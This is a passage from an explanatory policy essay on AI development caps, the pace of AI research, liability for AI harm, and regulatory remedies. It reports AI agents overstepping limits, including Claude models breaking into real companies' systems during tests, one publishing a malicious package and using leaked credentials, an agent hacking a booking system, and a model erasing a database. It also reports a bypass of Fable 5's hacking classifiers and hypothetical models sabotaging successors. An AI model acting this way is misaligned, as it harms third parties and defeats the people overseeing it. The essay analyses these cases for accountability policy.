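The third option is an age limit, under which companies could use a model for AI research only nine months or more after it finished training. This is roughly twenty times Anthropic's 14 days. The public would usually get each model before the company could use it to speed up research, and a misaligned model would have to wait longer for a chance to sabotage its successor. The limit would have little effect if AI didn't help researchers much, so sceptics about recursive self-improvement have less reason to oppose it. Auditors would have to decide what counted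 as AI research. The Project recommends either this option or the compute shares, but not both.

The fourth option, and the Project's ideal, is a ceiling on risk. Several outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing a catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates. A company could develop quickly if it had good evidence of safety. If it caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, it would have to withdraw that model or reduce the risk another way. Under a compute limit, the company could carry on more slowly without doing either.

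The Project's example of a ceiling is a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month. It supposes that a full-speed race from AI that fully automates programming to AI that beats top experts at almost everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of AI takeover. The regime might reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. Three companies at the ceiling for 18 months would indeed produce a total of about 42%, if their risks were independent:

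1 − 0.99^(3 × 18) ≈ 0.42

But if the ceiling slowed them so that the same progress took 30 months, the total would be about 60%. A monthly limit allows more total risk the longer the dangerous period lasts, so it would have to become stricter as development slowed. The Project admits that 1% is enormous. By comparison, American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

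Companies would also press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use a vague risk score to punish a company it disliked. A rule based on a fixed share of compute applies to everyone equally, and violations are easier to prove.

The Project's members agree that aggressive pacing should begin by the time AI can fully automate programming, but disagree about whether to begin now. They all support a trial, especially of the minimum for safety research.

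### The case for buying time

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, starts from the premise that making AI safe takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next generation safe, the failure might kill everyone. He argues that someone who accepts that this could happen but rejects any serious restraint has no plan for surviving it. He thinks governments should at least develop the ability to slow AI down if the evidence gets worse, though he doesn't conclude that they should stop it now.

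People often assume that rivals would never cooperate on this, because each would race whatever the other did. Carlsmith disagrees. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does and 10% if neither rushes. To see what follows, suppose that a future your country leads is worth 1, one its rival leads is worth 0.4, a future shared between them is worth 0.7 and extinction is worth 0. Suppose too that each has an even chance of winning if both race. (These values are invented, but the chances of extinction are Carlsmith's.) The expected value for your country is then:

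| | Rival races | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Your country races | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Your country waits | 0.16 | 0.63 |

A country should race if its rival races and wait if its rival waits. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all cooperate. It is easier to solve than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting no matter what the other does. With Carlsmith's odds, a country should prefer mutual restraint even if it valued a future led by its rival only an eighth as much as one it led itself.

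The result depends on what each side believes. A government that saw no risk of extinction would value racing at 1 if its rival waited and 0.7 if its rival raced. It would value waiting at 0.7 if its rival waited and 0.4 if its rival raced. It would therefore always race. It would also gain nothing from an agreement, because both sides waiting is worth the same to it as both sides racing. Carlsmith accepts that some governments may be like this. Persuading the rival that the danger is real and being able to check that it is waiting may therefore each matter as much as drafting the treaty.

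### China and the length of the lead

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. If American developers stopped and Chinese ones didn't, the danger would remain, and the most advanced AI would belong to someone the United States had less influence over.

Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. The AI Futures Project puts the current lead at four to eight months but thinks China would take about a year to close it, because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using American methods. A pause would leave less to copy. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 reached advanced hacking ability about five months after Mythos Preview, which is consistent with the estimated lead but doesn't show how fast Zhipu would have progressed without more advanced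 American models to follow.

The Project adds that American companies' security is far too weak to keep out another country's spies. If China can steal a superhuman model soon after an American company trains it, racing ahead doesn't produce much of a lead. Companies that slowed down and spent the time on security might end up further ahead. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its recent slowdown, which suggests there was plenty to fix.

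The United States could also speed up again if China got close. This is a good reply to the objection to a temporary cap, but it also means that such a cap could gain at most roughly a year. A cap lasting a decade would need China's agreement.

### A jump when the cap ends

Lifting a cap could be more dangerous than never having imposed one, because unused progress, called an overhang, builds up while the cap is in force. If a cap lasts three years and companies double their stock of chips every year, they finish with eight times as much compute. If methods also become six times as efficient each year, each operation achieves 216 times as much, and when the cap ends the companies can suddenly use about 1,700 times the effective compute they had at the start.

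Most of that jump comes from better methods, so it would be much smaller under MIRI's treaty, which restricts research on them. A cap only on the size of training runs would let this research continue. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and worries about it more under international agreements than under American law, because the agreements could last much longer. In a separate plan for a treaty, it proposed mutually assured compute destruction to protect against a sudden race if the agreement collapsed.

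A one-year domestic limit would leave a much smaller overhang. The government could also lift it gradually, although a company that expected the limit to end at the next election would still have a reason to stockpile chips and ideas.

### Delayed benefits

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, a delay would lead to deaths, and the people who died waiting would not benefit from a safer future.

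About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 6 million more deaths. There are about 8 billion people, so the delay would save more lives than it lost, on average, if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than about one in 1,300. This rough calculation counts only people alive today. Anyone who takes the AI Futures Project's estimates seriously should readily accept the delay, while someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a million should reject it.

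How much people would lose also depends on what the cap covers. Under the Project's second option, companies would have to devote 70% of their compute to customers, who might get more use out of existing models than they do now. MIRI's treaty would also let people keep using current AI, and it makes exceptions for narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Either proposal would delay any medical breakthrough that needed a more capable general model.

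### Safety research on weaker models

Developers learn how powerful models go wrong by studying powerful models. Amodei thinks this made the 2023 proposal for a pause rather pointless. He writes that trying to align the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believes researchers can learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

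If Amodei is right, a cap would help safety research if set near the current frontier but hurt it if set far below. MIRI's treaty would forbid new training runs of the size researchers now want to study, though they could still examine existing models. Scher and colleagues think alignment research is too immature for anyone to continue AI development safely, and would want years of success in alignment before lifting the restrictions. It is hard to see how researchers could build that record for superintelligence without testing anything close to it.

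Carlsmith expects AI systems themselves to do much of the alignment research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. The AI Futures Project would save most of the delay until late in the process, because a month of research by a very capable AI may achieve more than a year of research by a weaker one. Relying on AI for this research is risky if the AI is misaligned and deliberately does it badly. Waiting until late also means depending on a government to slow development just when the technology is most valuable and rivals are closest.

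### Power for whoever is exempt

If ordinary companies can't train the strongest models, somebody may still be allowed to train them for safety research or national defence. This concerns Carlsmith most when the limits are international. A body strong enough to restrain every country would resemble a world government in some respects, and could be dangerous even if it made AI safer. MIRI's treaty would begin with an executive council of the United States and China, and other countries would have little say over restrictions on their own research.

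Uncontrolled competition can also concentrate power, because the first company or country with superintelligence may leave everyone else behind. The objection that a cap concentrates power is therefore strongest against a cap that exempts a single secret project and weakest against one that applies to everybody, including governments. Publishing safety research and rotating the auditors would help, but a government that exempted its own military would be hard to audit.

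SB 27 would cover only companies that spend over $1 billion a year on frontier research, which spares start-ups a burden they couldn't bear. Lifland and colleagues worry that the large companies would get start-ups to do their research for them.

### Antitrust law

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less or improve their products more slowly, because such agreements harm customers. An agreement to limit the pace of AI development could look very similar. According to the Associated Press, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement.

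Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while Altman had said that safety work didn't need to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in November, most of those who answered opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, since companies might also use exempt meetings to protect their profits.

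The problem with an agreement between rivals largely disappears if a legislature sets the limit, because each company is then obeying the law. This is another advantage of the SAFE AI Act and SB 27 over a pact among developers. A company can also decide on its own to slow down, as Anthropic did, provided it doesn't coordinate with competitors.

### Strengthening society's defences

Some researchers would put more effort into preparing for capable AI than into preventing it. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues argue that controlling what models can do becomes less feasible over time, because building a model with any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can afford to do it. They recommend measures to help society avoid harmful uses of AI, defend against them and recover afterwards. To limit the harm from AI-assisted hacking, for example,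 a country could prosecute attackers, fix vulnerable software and make sure hospitals have backups.

These defences work no matter who built the model, even if it was a Chinese company or a criminal who never agreed to a cap. They don't require anyone to measure capability, and many would be worth having even if AI progress stopped. They could help with errors as well as misuse. For example, a good backup can restore a database whether a hacker deleted it or a coding agent deleted it by mistake.

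Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan defend a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take automated AI research seriously without assuming that it will lead to superintelligence, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

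Resilience also takes time to build. Project Glasswing gave its partners a head start of some months, but flaws still have to be repaired after they are found. Even a short cap could do a lot for resilience if defenders used it well. The case for relying on resilience alone is much weaker for a disaster that nobody could recover from. For example, backups would not help if an AI had taken control of the people who would restore them.

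### What each side has to be right about

The case for an American cap holds only if the country has months to spare and companies would use them to work on security and alignment instead of stockpiling ideas. Because the government could reverse a short cap, supporters don't have to be right about the exact chance of catastrophe. A year's slowdown is therefore easier to defend than an indefinite stop.

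MIRI's proposed treaty depends on many more assumptions than a milder plan does. The danger must be grave enough to justify restricting research worldwide, China must come to share that view, and inspectors must be able to find hidden chips before better methods make small clusters dangerous. But if superintelligence would kill everyone on the present course, the treaty's difficulty is no reason to prefer a milder plan that wouldn't prevent it.

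The argument for continuing to race holds only if the risk of losing control is tiny, or if one's own country is so much safer than its rival that winning is worth the danger. For the second to be true, an American company would have to lead in capability, keep its model from being stolen, and know how to control it. On the last point, METR found Anthropic's evidence far from adequate for ruling out misalignment.

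Relying on resilience works only if AI's effects arrive slowly enough for institutions to adapt and society can survive the first serious failures. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed is some evidence against the first condition, although faster progress inside a laboratory need not mean equally fast change in hospitals, banks or governments.

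## Who answers for harm when its cause is unclear

Even a well-enforced cap would not prevent all harm, and it is often hard to say who should answer for the rest. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his AI agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and bumped someone else from the class. The agent may have misunderstood what it was allowed to do (error), the man may have wanted it to cheat (misuse), or the agent may have recognised that hacking was off limits and done it anyway (misalignment). Which explanation is right affects who seems responsible, even though the harm is the same.

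### How responsibility slips away

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum identified four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers, and *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) applies her account to machine learning. The first is what she called the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a system that no one person seems responsible for what it does. The second is that developers treat bugs as inevitable. The third is that people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. The fourth is that software companies own their products but use terms of service to disclaim liability.

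One of her cases was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that in the 1980s gave massive overdoses to six patients, some of whom died. The software had faults, the manufacturer had dropped the mechanical safety locks used on earlier models, and hospital staff had grown used to obscure error messages. Each party could easily point to somebody else's contribution.

AI makes most of these barriers higher. A company may build an agent on one firm's model, run it on another firm's computers and sell it to a customer who gives it careless instructions. An engineer can usually trace an ordinary bug to a faulty line and the person who wrote it, but can't trace a language model's recklessness that way. A computer is also easier to blame when it apologises, as Claude Opus 5 did after it erased a live database.

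In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". People normally hold someone responsible for a machine only if that person could control it and predict roughly what it would do. If a machine learns from experience, its manufacturer and operator may be unable to do either. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

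The responsibility gap is narrower than it looks. A developer that can't predict a particular harmful act may still know that its model will do something similar about once in a million tasks, and it can answer for releasing the model anyway. Matthias's argument is also mainly about blame, and a company can owe compensation for harm it isn't to blame for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often conflate responsibility with liability.

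Sometimes the blame falls on the nearest human instead of disappearing. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, because they protect the technology's reputation by absorbing the blame, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the impact. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber, which had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. An employee who approves hundreds of an AI agent's commands a day could be blamed in a similar way for approving one that wipes a database.

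### Four break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In July 2026 Anthropic searched the records of its cybersecurity tests and found that Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth break-in, from January, that the first search had missed. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret from a simulated network built by Irregular, an outside company. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access. The prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits. Anthropic had also switched off the filters it puts on public models, to measure what the models could do.

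In a test, Claude Opus 4.7 tried and failed to break into a fictional company over about 1,800 actions, then found a real company with almost the same name. The model identified the company as real but treated it as part of the exercise. It downloaded users' records and deleted an account. The model attacked this company in four separate runs of the test.

Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, so that its fictional target would install it. It wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but then reasoned that the internet it was using was simulated. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One of them leaked credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

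An unreleased research model lost its target when the test environment automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. The model searched for it, broke into a neighbouring system and stopped when it recognised a real company's name. The January case involved an early version of Opus 4.6, which accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work. It tried to quit seven more times during the run, and also broke into an outsider's machine using a password it found in a file.

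Anthropic's explanation changed over the next six weeks. In July it considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed both operational security and two alignment problems. In September Anthropic admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. It now thought the models had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and had been reckless in pursuing their task.

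Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the clash of company names to human oversight and most of the problems to internet access controls. Irregular adds that the company Opus 4.7 attacked lacked several common security measures, and doesn't think that incident shows anything notable about a particular model.

Anthropic tested some of these explanations by replaying parts of the runs with details changed. Opus 4.7 acted against the real company in 69% of unmodified replays. Adding evidence that the company had existed for years made almost no difference, since the model had already identified it as real. A banner prohibiting access reduced the rate to 23%, and an explicit note from the operator reduced it to zero. Clearer instructions would probably have protected that company.

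Mythos 5 was harder to stop. Subtle evidence that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention that possibility but didn't significantly change its actions. When Anthropic stated outright that a server was on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

Mythos 5's training seems to have contributed to the harm. Anthropic had trained two versions of the model, one of which practised on impossible tasks where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the version without this practice, partly because it suspected that the practice made the model lazy and partly because employees found the released version more usable. It now says that leaving the practice out was a mistake. In a simulated version of the hacking test, Mythos 5 committed a severely harmful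 act about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

The unreleased research model mainly lacked a permitted way to end an impossible task. When Anthropic told it that it could stop without penalty, it did so every time within four turns of losing its target.

### Who would answer for the break-ins

All these explanations can be true together, but each suggests a different defendant:

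| What went wrong | Who might have to answer | Possible defence |
|---|---|---|
| The test network was open to the internet | Irregular, which built it, and Anthropic, which could have checked it | The two companies misunderstood each other |
| The prompt was false | Anthropic, which wrote it | Anthropic believed it was true |
| The model was reckless | Anthropic, which trained it | Nobody could have foreseen such behaviour |
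| The target was poorly secured | The organisation attacked, at least in part | It never agreed to take part in a test |

The defence that nobody could have foreseen the recklessness is fairly weak, because Anthropic had described milder forms of the same behaviour in earlier reports on its models. Irregular can't easily blame everything on Claude either, since Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* reports that Meta also blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular after one of Meta's models hacked another company.

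In law, harm can have several causes, so a court wouldn't have to choose one. A victim can sue every company whose carelessness contributed, and the companies can then argue over their shares of the liability. The involvement of many companies is therefore a manageable problem if the victim can prove that some of them were careless.

Proving the cause would have been hard here. The two organisations that Anthropic first managed to reach hadn't noticed the break-ins, and no outsider could have replayed the runs without access to the models. Anthropic disclosed the incidents voluntarily and agreed to let METR investigate, with access to transcripts and employees. METR can ask questions and pass judgement, so it largely serves as a forum in Bovens's sense. But it can't fine Anthropic or compensate anyone, and the main consequence it can impose is damage to Anthropic's reputation.

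Anthropic says it is approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a blameless culture for reviewing mistakes. That is a good way to encourage employees to be candid, but it doesn't determine who owes money to the security company whose database Mythos 5 entered.

A capability limit like the one Anthropic put on Opus 5 would probably not have prevented any of these incidents. The models in the first three used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the model in the fourth used an exposed password it found. Closing the internet connection would have been much more effective than making the models slightly worse at hacking.

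### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it was careless, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. The economist Steven Shavell compared the two in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Both give a company a reason to take precautions, but they differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity it does. For example, a careful driver still puts other people at risk when she makes unnecessary trips. After a crash, a court would normally ask how well she was driving, not whether she needed to go out, so a negligence rule gives her no reason to drive less.

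A developer's choice of capability can work the same way. In this invented example, a developer chooses among three capability levels and takes every precaution a court would expect at each. The harm falls on other people.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's gain before paying for harm | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Expected harm | 5 | 15 | 40 |
| Gain minus harm | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| Developer's profit under negligence | 40 | 60 | 70 |
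| Developer's profit under strict liability | 35 | 45 | 30 |

The middle level is best overall. A developer liable only for negligence pays nothing if it is careful, so it chooses the high level, the worst of the three. Strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm even if it is careful, so it chooses the middle level.

A court could get the same result under negligence by finding the developer careless for choosing the high level, since moving up from the middle adds 25 units of harm for only 10 of gain. But the court would need to know those numbers. A court can much more easily decide whether a developer skipped a standard test than whether it should have built a weaker model.

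Strict liability also makes an unclear cause less important. The person who lost a place in the fitness class would have to prove that the agent hacked the booking system, but not why it did so. The legislature would still have to decide whether the developer, the company that built the agent or the user should pay.

A good objection to strict liability is that it could discourage useful work, because a developer would pay for all the harm its model causes without collecting all the benefits. Suppose the high level also gave the public a benefit of 20 that the developer couldn't charge for, and the other levels gave none. The high level would then be best overall, at 50, but the developer would still choose the middle level.

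Strict liability, which makes a company pay regardless of fault, is better at compensating victims, but the company may settle without explaining anything. Negligence cases are slower and harder to win, but they may produce more of the explanation that accountability requires, because they can force a company to reveal how it tested a model and what warnings it ignored.

### When liability fails

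Strict liability works in the example only if the developer can pay. Suppose that the expected harm at each level is really a 1% chance of a loss a hundred times as large, and that the developer has assets of 1,000. It can't lose more than it has, so its expected payment is at most 10:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible loss | 500 | 1,500 | 4,000 |
| Most the developer can pay | 500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
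| Expected payment | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Developer's profit | 35 | 50 | 60 |

The developer goes back to the high level. If the disaster happens, the victims lose 4,000 and recover at most 1,000. Strict liability would make the developer prefer the middle level only if it had assets of more than 2,500. Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Lawyers call a defendant "judgment proof" when it doesn't have the money to pay.

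A cap at the middle level would solve this problem regardless of the developer's assets. The regulator might set it too low, because developers often know more than regulators about their own products. In this example, even a cap at the low level would give society a net gain of 35, compared with 30 without a cap. With other numbers, a cap set too low could easily be worse than no cap.

Compulsory insurance is an alternative to a cap. An insurer covering the whole loss would charge at least 40 for the high level and 15 for the middle, which would again make the middle level more profitable. This works only if the insurer can estimate the risk and pay the claim. According to EconoFact, insurers often doubt that they can cover large AI losses, because they lack reliable data and fear that the costs could be extremely high.

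Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), part of a lawsuit against five AI companies, paraphrases an amended filing in stronger terms, saying that the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite the risk. Companies list remote dangers in these filings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning isn't a forecast, but it does suggest that Shavell's problem could arise even for a very rich developer.

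The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When an AI system causes a modest harm in a way that could have led to an uninsurable disaster, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the risk of the disaster. The developer would then pay for that risk while it still had the money. The idea is attractive, but the court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never happened, using much the same uncertain evidence that a regulator would use to set a cap.

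Liability also fails if victims rarely win. In the first version of the example, even a developer that could pay for all the harm would choose the high level if it expected to pay for less than 40% of it. An unclear cause can easily reduce the expected share that far, because victims who can't tell what happened may never sue, or may sue and lose. Some victims also choose not to sue. The Independent Tribune reports that Hugging Face's chief executive has no plans to take OpenAI to court, although he worries about agents whose creators aren't accountable for what the agents do.

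### The law in December 2026

American victims will mostly have to rely on negligence claims. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely under current law to impose strict liability on AI developers, at least if the courts consider AI socially useful. Plaintiffs will have to show that a company was careless in testing, releasing or monitoring a model, and the industry is still working out what reasonable care involves. Plaintiffs may not have to explain how the model works internally. Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that alone.

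Hacking laws may be less useful to victims. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires intent, and according to law firms quoted by the Independent Tribune, no court has decided how to establish intent when an AI program breaks in without human direction. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) raises the same question about the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In Britain, whose main computer-crime law dates from 1990, the law firm Mishcon de Reya sees a possible gap where a company negligently or recklessly releases a system that does this kind of damage. American courts may soon have to answer some of these questions, since OpenAI faces a lawsuit over its agents' attacks (Kovacs, *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit*, 2026).

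California has removed one of Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability. Under Assembly Bill 316, a company that developed or used an AI system can't escape liability by blaming the system itself. The company can still argue that its conduct didn't cause the injury or that others share responsibility, so the problem of many hands remains.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer will be liable for harm from a defective product even if it wasn't careless. The victim must still show a defect, meaning that the product was less safe than people were entitled to expect. But a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and presume a defect if the company refuses. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume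 a defect, or that the defect caused the harm, if the victim shows that this is likely. When several companies are liable, the victim can recover the full amount from any of them.

These rules directly address harm that has an unclear cause or involves many parties, but they cover only some kinds of harm. Only individuals can claim, mainly for death, injury, damage to property or the loss of personal data files. A business whose database an agent wiped could not claim under the directive, and neither could the companies that Claude broke into. Manufacturers can also generally avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. A developer might try this defence if its model turned out to have misaligned goals that no existing test could detect.

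According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act in the United States would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This rule would suit the break-ins well, because victims wouldn't have to show whether a model had made a mistake or pursued the wrong goal. It seems less suited to misuse, where a criminal intended the harm, or to cases where an agent deletes a customer's own database, because the customer isn't a third party.

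In August, Axios reported that more than a dozen state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about the Hugging Face break-in, a sign that they might act under existing consumer-protection, privacy or computer-crime laws without waiting for Congress. OpenAI also faced a dozen lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to deaths, mental distress and a "dangerous public nuisance". A chatbot may not need to be very capable to cause such harm, so capping the capabilities of future models would probably do little to prevent it.

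Consumer-protection law may offer a way to hold AI companies accountable when the cause of harm is unclear. American authorities have taken action against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their cybersecurity safeguards before a breach, according to the Independent Tribune. In a similar case against an AI company, the main issue would be whether the company had misled people about its safeguards. The authorities might not need to establish whether the model had made a mistake or knowingly broken the rules.

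### What a cap adds to accountability

A cap by itself only reduces the amount of harm to account for. Moving from the high level to the middle one in the example cuts expected harm from 40 to 15, but it gives the remaining victims no right to an explanation or compensation. If a developer limits its own models and can drop the limit whenever it likes, it doesn't have to answer to anyone for that decision either.

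A legal cap on a model's capabilities can make the developer accountable only for whether it obeyed the cap. If it didn't, a regulator could demand an explanation and impose a penalty before anyone was harmed, without having to prove what the model intended or how an accident happened. This would be better than waiting for a lawsuit, but it depends on a measure of capability that the developer can't easily manipulate. Otherwise, people would argue about test scores instead of the cause of harm.

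A cap could also weaken accountability for the harm it doesn't prevent. A developer that stayed below the limit might argue that it had done everything the law required, even if it had connected a reckless model to the internet and told the model it was offline. The legislature could prevent this by stating that obeying the cap is no defence to a claim for damages.

With that rule in place, a cap could make liability work better. At the high level, the possible loss is 4,000, four times the developer's assets. At the middle level it is 1,500, which would still leave victims 500 short, but a modest insurance policy could cover that shortfall.

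## Restricting a model as a penalty or remedy

A cap applies to every developer in advance. After a failure, a regulator can instead restrict the model involved, by making its developer delete it, withdraw it from sale or switch off part of the service. Whether this holds the developer to account depends on four things: whether the restriction identifies a responsible party, whether that party has to explain its conduct, whether it faces consequences, and whether anyone repairs the harm. Repair isn't part of Bovens's definition of accountability, but victims would probably consider it the most important of the four.

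Only deletion destroys a model's capability. After a withdrawal or suspension, the developer still has the model but can't offer it to some or all of its users.

### Deleting models built on wrongly obtained data

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, has made several companies delete models they built from data they had no right to use. If a company had to delete only the data, it could keep the product it wanted the data for.

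In 2021, Everalbum, which made a photo-storage app, settled FTC allegations that it had misled users about facial recognition and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The company had also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition for businesses. It had to delete the resulting models as well as the photos, but it paid no fine. It said it had already launched a newer model that didn't use its customers' photos, so losing the old ones may have done it little harm.

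In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to pay $1.5 million over Kurbo, its weight-loss app for children as young as eight. The FTC alleged that the app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. WW had to destroy any algorithms it had derived from that data.

The 2023 Rite Aid case is closer to the problem of unreliable AI. The pharmacy chain used facial recognition to look for suspected shoplifters, and the software often matched the wrong people. Staff followed, searched or publicly accused innocent customers. The FTC made Rite Aid delete the images and the models developed from them, and banned it from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years. The ban protected future customers regardless of what had caused the false matches, but the order did not compensate the people staff had wrongly accused.

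In each case the FTC published a complaint describing what it believed the company had done. A company that settles usually doesn't have to admit or justify the alleged conduct, so the public gets only the regulator's explanation.

Deletion is harder to apply to a frontier model. A developer can retrain a small facial recognition model fairly cheaply, but retraining a large language model on trillions of words is expensive. If only a tiny share of those words came from an unlawful source, deleting the whole model could be far out of proportion to the violation. The developer might offer unlearning instead, but unlearned knowledge often comes back after further training.

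Deletion can also destroy evidence. After Anthropic's models broke into outside systems, replaying the tests on those same models helped the company learn why. If a regulator had made Anthropic delete the models in July, nobody could have done that. A sensible deletion order would require the developer to keep a sealed copy for investigators.

### Suspending a service

A suspension is easier to reverse. In February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator got the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop offering new downloads of its chatbot app while it examined how the company handled personal data. People who already had the app could keep using it. In April, the regulator found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent, and told DeepSeek to have that data destroyed. The app returned to app stores at the end of the month.

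South Koreans could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models while its app was suspended. This didn't matter much, because someone who runs a model on their own computer isn't sending prompts to DeepSeek. If the regulator had been worried about what the model could do, the suspension would have achieved very little.

### The export controls on Fable 5

Soon after Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past its hacking classifiers. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the information to the US government.

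The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) relays the government's version from David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, that Anthropic refused, and that export controls were a last resort. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the technique as essentially asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The company said it had seen the technique reveal only a few minor, already-known vulnerabilities.

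At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department ordering it to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

The department had used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public consultation. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known US use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

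It isn't clear that the law allowed Commerce's order. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from every country. Fable 5's users receive answers to their prompts but not the model's parameters, and Commerce had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign rival might use the answers to train a copy. Rozenshtein notes that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many of its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

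Anthropic spent the next two weeks examining the report with Amazon and the government. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Fable 5 had also written code to exploit one of them, and every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5. If so, the technique gave attackers almost no extra capability, and switching off Fable 5 did almost nothing to limit them. Officials may still have worried that someone who could get past the classifiers for a minor task would soon do it for a dangerous one, but they did not publish the evidence an outsider would need to judge.

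On 26 June the government let a group of American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but the government had approved its users. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

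Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that as conditions of the restoration, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

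### Who explained, and who paid

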